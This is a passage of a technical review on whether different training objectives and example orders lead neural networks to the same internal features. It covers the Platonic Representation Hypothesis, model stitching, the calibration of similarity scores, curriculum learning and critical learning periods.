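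Task performance didn't significantly predict any of the three measures of understanding. Localizability had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy (p = 0.33), −0.54 with performance at dividing pictures into labelled regions, and 0.12 with performance at working out which patches belong to the same object. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish that or to rule out a moderate trade-off. In a sample this small, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant, so the −0.77 correlation between plausibility and region labelling wasn't.

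Two other properties did predict the scores. Models whose items respond to small, well-defined areas had higher localizability, with a correlation of 0.91, and their items were easier to describe. Localizability also correlated with agreement with people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS (0.84), but not significantly with agreement on fine distinctions. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. Colin and colleagues suggest training for local features and for human-like broad categories, but they didn't train any models to test either idea.

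## Whether different training objectives lead to the same features

CLIP seems to have a feature for Brazil that DINOv2 lacks, but networks trained on different signals have much in common. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks become more alike as they improve, regardless of their objective or whether they learn from images or text. If so, the choice of supervision may matter less as models grow.

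### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and a good enough model of either should reflect the things that produced them.

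The main argument is that each additional task rules out some representations. Many representations can separate dogs from cats, but fewer can also support naming breeds and judging distances, so networks that do many tasks well should have more similar representations. If there is a single best representation, larger networks are also more likely to find it. A large network could still solve its tasks in a needlessly complicated way, but Huh and colleagues expect simplicity bias to prevent this and to be stronger in larger networks.

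They also derive what the shared representation could be in an idealised world made of discrete events. A contrastive network learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. At the optimum, the dot product of its representations of a and b is, up to a constant,

ln [P(a | b) / P(a)]

which is high when a occurs near b more often than it does in general. If a lead appears in 1% of all scenes but in 10% of scenes near a dog, the value is ln 10, or about 2.3. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one caption, different from those of every other event. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so an image network and a text network arrive at the same dot products. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. The derivation also covers only contrastive training, so it doesn't imply that a network trained on class labels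 ends up in the same place.

The evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Let Nₖᴬ(i) be the k nearest neighbours of item i in network A, and Nₖᴮ(i) its k nearest neighbours in network B. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all items of

|Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model by giving the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model the captions of those pictures.

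Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data, and found that those that did well on more tasks shared more nearest neighbours with each other. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. Supervision still made a difference, since CLIP agreed with language models more than other vision models did, and fine-tuning it on ImageNet classes reduced the agreement. The highest agreement score between a vision model and a language model was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

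### Model stitching

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested whether one network could use another's representation, which neighbour scores don't show. They stitched the first layers of network B to the last layers of network A and trained only the connecting layer. The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus A's error.

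The connecting layer has to be weak, or it could do the classifying itself. In convolutional networks it only mixes the channels at each position in the image. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched untrained first layers to trained last layers. The penalty was high when the stitch was deep in the network but low near the input, so a successful stitch in the early layers is weak evidence that two networks learned the same features.

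They then took ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels, using SimCLR, DINO and another self-supervised method, and stitched them to one trained with labels. Stitching lowered accuracy by at most about five percentage points at any layer. In a similar test with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the drop was at most three points, although a widely used similarity score for the same layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Evidently, a simple connection was enough to give the label-trained layers the information they needed from the self-supervised networks.

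Label schemes mattered more in later layers. The first half of the layers from a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked as well in a ten-class network as the ten-class network's own layers, but the later layers did not. This fits the earlier evidence that coarse labels affect the last layers most.

A successful stitch may not mean that the representations match. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected every layer of 16 small ResNets to every layer of the others. Stitches from a late layer into a much earlier one reached high accuracy, though one would expect those layers to represent different things. The late layer may have kept enough detail for the stitch to work, or the connecting layer may have learned to produce unnatural activity that happens to trigger the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues measured how far the stitched activity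 was from normal activity to decide between these explanations, but the results were inconclusive.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) suggests a stricter test, in which the connecting layer must reproduce the receiving network's activity in all layers up to the second-to-last, as well as its outputs. Requiring an exact match at the stitch itself would be too strict, because it would count differences that don't affect the later layers.

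*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves an upper bound on stitching error that depends on the similarity of the two representations, so high similarity implies that stitching will work. The CIFAR-10 result shows that stitching can also work when similarity is low, so the converse does not seem to hold in general.

### Five pictures with the same neighbours and different distances

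Similarity scores can also disagree with each other. Imagine that two networks each represent a picture with a single number.

| Network | Poodle | Beagle | Cat | Bus | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 15 |

Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. The poodle and the beagle are closest to each other, as are the bus and the lorry, and the cat is closest to the beagle. But network A separates animals from vehicles, whereas network B mainly separates the cat from everything else. In A, the poodle is at a distance of 3 from the cat and 10 from the bus. In B, those distances are 11 and 3.

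A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the points. In A the links are poodle–beagle, beagle–cat, cat–bus and bus–lorry. In B, poodle–bus replaces cat–bus, so the trees share three of their four links.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the networks' full tables of dot products. If K and L are these tables after subtracting each network's average representation, then

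CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

With one unit per network, this equals the squared correlation between the two rows of numbers. The last column below gives the average score when we randomly shuffle B's five numbers among the pictures.

| Measure | Score | Average by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Two nearest neighbours (k = 2) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spanning tree | 0.75 | 0.40 |
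| CKA | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The networks agree perfectly by one measure but only slightly better than chance by another. Even the neighbour score falls sharply when k increases from 1 to 2.

### Calibrating for width and depth

Chance can also raise similarity scores when networks are compared on a thousand pictures. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that large networks can get high scores even when their representations are unrelated. For unrelated representations with d units and n inputs, the average CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the comparison of vision and language models. The average neighbour score for unrelated representations is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours considered, and does not depend on d.

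Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects in four steps:

1. Shuffle the items so that captions no longer match their pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer.
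2. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
4. Replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. They conclude that models' representations are increasingly similar in which items are close together, but not in how close they are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

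### Larger picture sets and spanning trees

With only 1,024 pictures, even the nearest neighbours may not be very similar, and two models may share a neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched for neighbours in much larger sets. For one vision model and one language model, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Scores between two vision models or two language models stayed much more stable.

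A photograph of a car illustrates the difference. In a large collection, the vision model's closest match might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both matches are sensible, but they differ. When k grew in proportion to the collection, the score held steady, which suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Stronger language models and richer captions didn't produce agreement on this finer arrangement.

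In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the contrast between local and global similarity was misleading. Neighbour scores compare only which items are related, while CKA also depends on distances, so the two differ in more than whether they are local or global. Spanning trees allow a fairer comparison because they connect the whole set but can be compared link by link without using distances. After calibration, agreement on spanning trees grew with model ability, as agreement on neighbours did.

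You and colleagues then weighted each shared link by how well its length matched in the two networks. Under their most lenient setting, a link twice as long in one network as in the other counts half, and under the strictest it counts for almost nothing. As the requirement became stricter, agreement fell and its trend with model ability flattened, for both neighbours and spanning trees. This supports the view that models converge on relations between items much more than on distances.

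### The reply to calibration

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) replies to all of these studies. It arranges the measures in a lattice, a partial ordering in which agreement on a stronger measure guarantees agreement on the weaker ones below it. Exact agreement on all distances is at the top and implies agreement on neighbours and on spanning trees, but neither of those two determines the other.

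Their most important point concerns the calibration threshold. The average chance value of CKA for one pair of layers is

√(p_A · p_B) / (n − 1)

where p_A and p_B are the layers' effective numbers of dimensions. (In the five-picture example both are 1, which gives 0.25.) When the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the threshold follows the highest chance value, which may come from a different pair of layers. Suppose a small model has a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, and a larger one has a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.55. Their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so an upward trend has become a downward one.

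Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The table shows the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, compared with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained after calibration in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. In all four model families, the trend also kept its sign after calibration when only the middle layers or only the last layers were compared. The loss of the trend can therefore come from calibrating a maximum, and global convergence remains an open question.

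Their results don't establish global convergence either. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to their prediction. Normalising the activity differently turned the BLOOMZ trends in the middle layers negative, for both CKA and the neighbour score. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA came in only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

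The reply to Koepke and colleagues is only partly convincing. A larger set at a fixed k tests finer distinctions, which explains some of the fall in agreement. But the fall depends on which models are compared. As the set grew 64-fold, the neighbour score between vision and language models dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the score between language models that differed only in their random seeds barely changed. The drop therefore shows that vision and language models differ in the fine distinctions they make.

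Each spanning tree links every item to its nearest neighbour. In the five-picture example, all three shared links are nearest-neighbour links. In the pretrained models, about 88% of shared links were of this kind, so agreement on trees mostly repeats agreement on nearest neighbours. The other links matched more often than chance, but their match rate showed no clear trend with model size.

### How objectives can change distances

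Shi and colleagues also proved that a change of objective can alter distances while leaving their order intact. They compared a loss of the type used in SimCLR with the squared contrastive loss that Xue and colleagues analysed, in an idealised model with a finite set of inputs. With enough data, a squared distance D under the SimCLR-type loss becomes

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

under the other, where t is a constant called the temperature. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. Nearest neighbours and spanning trees match exactly, but CKA stays below 1 however much data there is. Reaching the same order can take a lot of data, though. In simulations, none of 96 pairs of networks agreed on the order of all distances among eight test inputs after about 270 million examples, and 94 did after 17 billion.

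Pretrained vision and language models differ by more than this. Allowing any order-preserving change of distances explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit. Some differences in distance may also be unrelated to the objective. Two linear autoencoders trained the same way without weight decay kept different distances however much data they had. This is because the output layer can undo a stretched representation, as Braun and colleagues showed for linear networks. With weight decay, the autoencoders' distances agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples.

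Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation in terms of features. They model a representation as

f(x) = A(z ⊙ m) + noise

where z lists which attributes the input has, m gives their strengths, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and A turns the result into activity. The attributes depend only on the input, while the strengths and A also depend on the network and its training. Two dogs share many attributes, so they are close in every network, but how close depends on the strengths. On this account, different objectives give the same features different strengths.

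Bangachev and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features often agreed better across networks than the original activations did. Networks also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which suggests that scarce data leaves more noise. But the researchers' model assumes that every network represents the same attributes, so it can't show that CLIP and DINOv2 do.

### Language models that agree before they answer

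Networks may also represent a problem similarly but solve it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and avoiding popular misconceptions. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be right. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

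Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), except in mathematics, where they were more alike on the easier problems. Pairs of models had a higher CKA when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906), so high similarity didn't mean that two models would agree.

Usama and Chang compared the models' activity and answers but didn't identify the steps each model took to reach its answer, so their evidence doesn't establish a difference in reasoning. The late layers also prepare the output, which may require different representations in models with different vocabularies. Usama and Chang's causal test is weak too. Removing the activity that predicted correctness changed at most 5.5% of answers, but the probes used in this test were right only 66% of the time when applied to other models,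 while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time.

### Where the agreement comes from

In a control comparison, Usama and Chang found that untrained language models were, surprisingly, more similar to each other (average CKA of 0.864) than trained ones were (0.612). Similar architectures can therefore produce high similarity before training, and training can reduce it. Untrained networks are a useful baseline, as they are for probes, because shuffling the items doesn't remove similarity that comes from architecture.

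Large models may also learn similar features because they train on overlapping parts of the web. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also tend to build systems that imitate people and suit the available hardware. Their best evidence that the similarity comes from the world itself concerns colour. Representations learned from words that occur together in text and from colours that occur together in pictures both arranged colours much as people perceive them, although the two networks had no pictures or sentences in common. But people who see colours wrote the text, so human perception may have shaped both representations.

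The training objective also affects how well a similarity score measured on one set of images generalizes to others. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets to test whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. Relative similarity was most consistent among self-supervised models, and less consistent among models trained on class labels or on images with text. Architecture and size seemed to matter little. Because objectives, data and architectures are correlated across published models, this comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the objective. It does show that two label-trained networks may have similar representations of ImageNet images but less similar representations of other images.

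### What a similarity score can miss

Two networks can get a high similarity score and still differ in the feature a researcher cares about. Suppose they share 99 independent features of equal strength, and one of them also has a feature for Brazil that is just as strong. Their CKA is √(99/100), or about 0.995. If Brazil appears in one picture in ten thousand, a test set of 1,024 pictures will probably contain no example of it. Stitching could miss the difference too, since classifying ImageNet images doesn't require recognising Brazil.

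A low score can be equally misleading. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding a thousand random units to a network lowers its CKA with the original, although nothing useful has changed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore argues that researchers can't assess claims of convergence until they specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore. Klabunde and colleagues report that ignoring every linear change is too permissive when there are few inputs. But models of different widths and objectives will generally fail a test that requires equal distances.

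Even if models converge on the same features, those features wouldn't necessarily be easy to understand. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many models could share a feature for which people have no concept.

### What a representation is about

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations learned from different kinds of data align, but raises a philosophical objection to concluding that they converge on a shared model of reality. It argues that events in the world are not themselves a representation, so representations can't converge to them. One could reply that networks converge on a statistical description of those events, which is closer to what Huh and colleagues derive.

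Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a harder problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a pattern of activity usually occurs when there is a dog, but a horse in poor light also produces it, the pattern could represent dogs, or it could represent dogs and badly lit horses. Correlation can't settle which, because the pattern correlates with both. Comparing the network with a second one that makes the same mistake wouldn't settle it either, because the two would score as perfectly similar in both cases.

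Landau and Keren suggest looking at function, meaning what the rest of the system uses a pattern of activity for and what counts as success. Some philosophers tie function to evolution, but others, including Nicholas Shea, allow it to come from learning. On the second view, two networks with identical activity could represent different things because they were trained on different objectives. Suppose one network learned to find dogs for a photo album, and another learned to detect any animal that might run into the road. On pictures of dogs and parked cars, the same pattern could occur in both. If a deer then produces that pattern in both networks, only the album network has made a mistake.

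## The order of training examples and tasks

Training can present the same examples in different orders, even when the objective and label scheme stay the same. Most curricula go from easy to hard. Jeffrey Elman argued for "the importance of starting small" in 1993, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues turned easy-to-hard training into a general method for machine learning in 2009. The survey *Curriculum Learning* (2021) lists faster convergence and better accuracy as benefits of such training, but the first claim has held up much better than the second.

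### Saving time

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 networks to find out when ordering helps. They rated each picture's difficulty by how reliably networks trained without it classified it correctly. Training started with easy, hard or randomly chosen pictures, and a pacing function set how much of the dataset the network trained on at each step. The researchers tried 180 pacing functions with each of the three orders on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

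No order did significantly better than ordinary training. Many curricula beat the average ordinary run, but with hundreds of combinations, some will do so by luck. The advantage disappeared when Wu and colleagues ran ordinary training a similar number of times and kept the best results. The random order had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Starting with easy pictures helped when training was short. On CIFAR-100, it made no difference in runs of 17,600 steps, but it raised accuracy in runs of 1,760 steps and raised it more in runs of 352. It also helped when 20% to 80% of the labels were wrong. At two of those noise levels, however, the best pacing functions excluded all the wrongly labelled pictures, so the gain there came from selecting data rather than ordering it.

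Convolutional networks with different architectures and optimisers learned pictures in a similar order. Showing the easy pictures first hardly changed this order, while showing the hard ones first made networks learn hard pictures sooner. Final accuracy was about the same in both cases.

These results concern accuracy, not features. Many of the curricula also ended with training on the whole dataset, which may have removed earlier differences.

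*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The labels depend on only some of the inputs, and an example is easy if the irrelevant inputs vary little. In the case the paper illustrates, training on easy examples first speeds up learning but improves final performance only modestly.

### Curricula for parity functions

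Training order can greatly shorten learning on some problems. Suppose an input has d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. To learn this parity function, the network has to find which k bits matter. If every bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, a single relevant bit gives no information about the label. Even two of three relevant bits predict the label no better than none, so gradient descent gets no signal of partial progress.

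The relevant bits become visible if most bits are +1. Let μ be a bit's average value. The covariance between the label and a relevant bit is

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1)

and the covariance with an irrelevant bit is zero. With three relevant bits and balanced inputs, μ is 0 and so is the covariance. If 90% of the bits are +1, μ is 0.8 and the covariance is 0.64 − 0.41 = 0.23.

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, used this for a curriculum that starts with biased inputs and then switches to balanced ones. They proved that a two-layer network can then learn the parity of k bits, for any even k, with an amount of computation that is at most a fixed power of d. With balanced inputs alone, the exponent grows with k for gradient methods of limited precision. Training only on biased inputs isn't enough, because they almost never contain similar numbers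 of +1 and −1, and the network makes mistakes on inputs that do.

In that comparison, the curriculum network trains on examples that the other network never sees. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, instead gave both networks the same dataset of mostly balanced inputs and a small share of biased ones. The curriculum network trains on the biased inputs first and then on the full dataset. If the biased share is below d⁻⁴, the curriculum network needs a number of steps roughly proportional to d, while a network trained in random order needs at least on the order of d².

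With 100 bits, that share is one example in 100 million, so the biased examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient unless the network trains on them separately. The proof of the lower bound also requires noise in the gradients and a parity of at least six bits. In experiments, Abbe and colleagues found that the curriculum helped in less extreme settings too.

In the procedure that the proof analyses, the first layer trains only on the biased inputs and then stays fixed, so the hidden features come entirely from the first phase. This shows how early examples can shape features. However, the theorem is about the number of training steps, so it doesn't show that random order leads to different features in the end.

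Early examples can also teach a network the wrong features. Cornacchia and Mossel describe a target that is the parity of one set of bits when the input has few +1s, and of a different set when it has many. A network that starts on inputs with few +1s learns about the first set, which may not help it find the second. They proved that for every curriculum with a bounded number of stages, there is a target of this kind that noisy gradient descent cannot learn in any polynomial number of steps. They conjecture that changing the inputs gradually would help.

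### How a discarded direction stays discarded

Order could have a lasting effect if early training suppresses a feature that would be useful for later examples. In the simplest two-layer network, with output w₂w₁x, the gradient on w₁ is proportional to w₂, and vice versa. If x wasn't useful for the early examples and both weights are now 0.01, each receives a hundredth of the gradient it would receive if the other weight were 1. Similarly, when activity along a direction in a larger hidden layer is close to zero, the weights that read from that direction hardly change.

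In this simple network, the result is a delay. Suppose both weights equal u and the remaining error pushes their product up with constant strength g. Then u grows at the rate gu, and going from 0.01 to 1 takes a time of ln(100)/g, or about 4.6/g. With three layers, u grows at the rate gu², and the same growth takes 99/g. With four layers it takes about 5,000/g, which may be longer than any practical training run.

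The delay can become permanent. Weight decay may shrink small weights faster than the gradient enlarges them, and a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input gets no gradient. The pull g may also fade, as in gradient starvation.

### Learning exceptions after a rule

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (November 2026), Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a curriculum can bring back discarded directions. They had people and networks sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wing shape, body pattern and antennae. For a given participant, the rule might be that one wing shape meant good and the other bad. This rule gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the two that combined a particular body pattern with a particular type of antennae.

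The 207 participants each had five blocks of 48 trials, with feedback after every answer. In the simple-to-complex order, the share of exceptions rose in equal steps from 0% in the first block to 50% in the last. The complex-to-simple order reversed this, and a third group had 25% exceptions throughout. Everyone was meant to see each bug equally often. Participants then took a test without feedback.

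Rubruck and colleagues also trained one network for each participant, on the same sequence of bugs that person had seen. Each network had three inputs, 32 hidden ReLU units and one output. The weights started small, and random noise disturbed the hidden activity on every trial. The researchers chose the learning rate and noise level to match the people's learning curves. The table shows which strategy best fitted the answers at test. The remaining people and networks used some other strategy or answered at random.

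| Order | People: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| Constant mixture | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

People and networks both tended to learn the rule first and misapply it to the bugs that were exceptions, so their accuracy on those bugs fell below chance early in training. Compared with a constant mixture, the simple-to-complex order raised the networks' test accuracy on exceptions by 0.071 (on a scale from 0 to 1) but lowered their accuracy on the other bugs by 0.024. People improved on both. The networks' gain on exceptions appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise that the researchers tried.

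To see whether the hidden representations had changed, they measured dimensionality with the participation ratio

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the eight bugs' representations along their i-th principal direction. Two equally strong directions give 2, but variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2. The average was 2.37 after the simple-to-complex order and 2.27 after the constant mixture. This is a small difference, but it was in the expected place. The two exceptions were further apart along the direction that separates them from each other, while separation along the rule's direction was about the same. Across all the networks, those with higher dimensionality did better on exceptions, with a correlation of 0.70.

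The participation ratio measures how evenly variance is spread, so it says more about feature strength than about what a probe could decode.

### An identical final block

The networks' results might have reflected only the bugs they saw last. The final block had 50% exceptions in the simple-to-complex order and none in the complex-to-simple order. Rubruck and colleagues therefore retrained every network with a sixth block of 48 trials, in which all groups had 25% exceptions.

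Averaged over 20 random seeds, the benefit of the simple-to-complex order on exceptions was 0.063 without the extra block and 0.040 with it, so roughly a third of the benefit came from recent practice. Complex-to-simple networks had scored 0.129 lower on exceptions than networks trained on the constant mixture, but after the extra block there was no significant difference. The simple-to-complex networks' disadvantage on the other bugs also disappeared.

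The final phase lasted only 48 trials, and the remaining 0.040 might shrink further in a longer one. Accuracy is the only result that Rubruck and colleagues report after the extra block. The difference between 2.37 and 2.27 comes from networks whose last blocks differed, so it might also be partly a recency effect.

Training lasted only 240 trials, so a network saw each bug about 30 times. Networks trained on the constant mixture typically needed 144 trials before their accuracy on exceptions passed 60%, and five of the 63 never reached that level. Many of these networks were probably still learning when training stopped. The study therefore shows that order affected the representation after 240 trials, but not whether the difference was permanent or due to slower learning. Training the same networks for thousands of trials would distinguish the two.

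### Pretraining on a simpler or a richer task

If curricula work by restoring discarded directions, they should help more when a network has discarded more of them. In a second experiment, Rubruck and colleagues first trained networks on different bugs. A single feature determined the category for half the networks, while for the others the category depended on whether two features matched (XOR), which requires using both. All the networks then learned a rule with two exceptions, either in the simple-to-complex order or with a constant mixture.

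They also ran a control in which the hidden layer stayed frozen at its random starting weights and only the output layer learned.

| Hidden layer | Pretraining | Dimensionality after pretraining | Benefit of the curriculum on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | One feature | 1.09 | 0.051 |
| Trained | XOR | 2.93 | 0.018 |
| Frozen | One feature | 3.36 | 0.111 |
| Frozen | XOR | 3.36 | 0.113 |

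The curriculum helped almost three times as much after one-feature pretraining when the hidden layer was trained, but the type of pretraining made no difference when the layer was frozen. This is good evidence that pretraining affects the curriculum's benefit by changing the hidden representation.

It is weaker evidence that curricula help by restoring discarded directions. The frozen networks gained more from the curriculum than the trained ones, even though their hidden representations couldn't expand. An output layer can apparently benefit from the simple-to-complex order without new hidden features. The sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable, because the frozen networks started with weights 100 times larger, but restoring discarded directions can't be the only reason curricula help.

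The second experiment also had no identical final block. In the first experiment, recent practice accounted for 0.023 of the benefit, more than the entire 0.018 benefit after XOR pretraining. Some or all of the benefit after XOR pretraining may therefore be temporary.

A group of 1,027 people did the same tasks. In the last block, the curriculum raised the share of people who used both the rule and the exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8% after one-feature pretraining, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after XOR pretraining. The curriculum also helped more with exceptions at test after one-feature pretraining than after XOR pretraining (p = 0.02).

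The researchers used reaction times as a stand-in for brain activity, which they did not measure. People tend to slow down when a feature they are attending to changes from one trial to the next. Participants who slowed down mainly for changes in the relevant feature by the end of one-feature pretraining later gained more from the curriculum. This fits the theory, although a person can ignore a feature without losing the ability to represent it.

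### Critical learning periods

Longer experiments give better evidence for lasting effects. Kittens and children can permanently lose vision in an eye that doesn't receive clear images early in life, even if the eye is later corrected. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They began with blurred pictures, made by shrinking each from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. After a varying number of epochs, they switched to clear pictures and trained for 160 more.

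If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one that had seen only clear pictures, and in the worst case its final error was about three times as high. All the networks had the same number of clear epochs at the end, so the final phase was identical, and it was far longer than 48 trials.

The blurred pictures, however, added to the training data as well as changing its order. Achille and colleagues isolated timing better in another experiment, where they kept the blur to 40 epochs and varied when it began. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30 and little or none when it began late.

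The learning rate normally fell by 3% per epoch, which could have left too little time to recover from a long period of blur. But a constant learning rate gave a similar pattern over a longer period. The pattern was also similar with the Adam optimiser, with a ResNet-18, and with a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits.

Networks recovered fully from early training on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels. Upside-down pictures still contain edges and fine textures, so most features learned from them remain useful, and new labels mainly require changes near the output. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about pictures from noise but learns from blurred ones that pictures lack fine detail.

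They also measured how strongly the output depended on the weights in each layer, using the Fisher information

tr(F) = E‖∇_w log p(y|x)‖²

where ∇_w is the gradient with respect to the weights and y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. In a normal network, the middle layers had the highest values. After 100 epochs of blur, the last layers dominated, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped after the pictures became clear. This suggests that the features differ and not only the accuracy, but it is a measurement of weights. A probe for fine texture would be more direct.

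*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) examined how early training affects the representation itself, using a network that receives two inputs through separate early layers, like two eyes, and combines them later. After normal training, the combined units depended about equally on both inputs. If one input was blurred for a short time at the start, the units encoded only the other input, even after 180 more epochs with both inputs clear. Longer blurring reduced final accuracy more, and deeper networks suffered more lasting damage.

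*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds the effect even in linear networks with two competing pathways. A pathway that falls behind early learns every feature more weakly. The effect depends on the structure of the data and grows with depth, as one would expect from the delays of 4.6/g, 99/g and 5,000/g.

Poor early input doesn't always do harm. The infant-like images of Lu and colleagues strengthened a ResNet-50's preference for shape, but reduced contrast contributed more than blur, so the two results don't contradict each other. Early images can steer a network towards coarse features, and whether this helps depends on the later task.

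### Repeating the same order of examples

Curricula change which examples a network sees at each stage. In *The Order Is The Message* (March 2026), LeDoux instead used the same examples in every epoch and varied only their order. He trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 9,973, using 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all possible pairs.

| Order within each epoch | Accuracy on new pairs |
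|---|---|
| Sorted by the remainder of a after division by 99, then by a | 99.5% at epoch 487 |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% at epoch 659 |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs, the same as guessing |

Networks usually solve this kind of modular addition task by placing each number *a* on a circle at the angle 2πF*a*/9,973, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. The frequency F can take many values, and a network combines several to identify the answer precisely. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network uses.

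LeDoux's sorted order determined which frequency was strongest early in training. That frequency was 101, which is 9,973/99 rounded to the nearest whole number. It was the same on all six random seeds, although each seed gave the network different starting weights and different training pairs. This included one network whose accuracy never exceeded about 25%. In the run LeDoux examined in detail, the network then added 202, 404, 808 and so on.

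Comparing the sorted and reshuffled networks doesn't show whether order changes the final features, because the reshuffled network only memorised its training pairs and might have generalised much later. The two networks trained in fixed orders are easier to compare, since both reached 99.5% accuracy. The network trained in a repeated random order first settled on a frequency of 2,205, but by the end its strongest frequency was 3,234. So two networks trained on the same pairs from the same starting weights, but in different orders, computed nearly the same function with different internal features.

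LeDoux explains the effect through consecutive updates. If the network trains on batch A and then on batch B, with learning rate η, the gradient for B becomes approximately

∇L_B − ηH_B∇L_A

where the first term is the gradient that B would have produced without A, and H_B describes how that gradient changes as the weights change. The second term depends on which batch came before. When the order changes every epoch, these terms largely cancel over time, but when it stays the same, they can add up.

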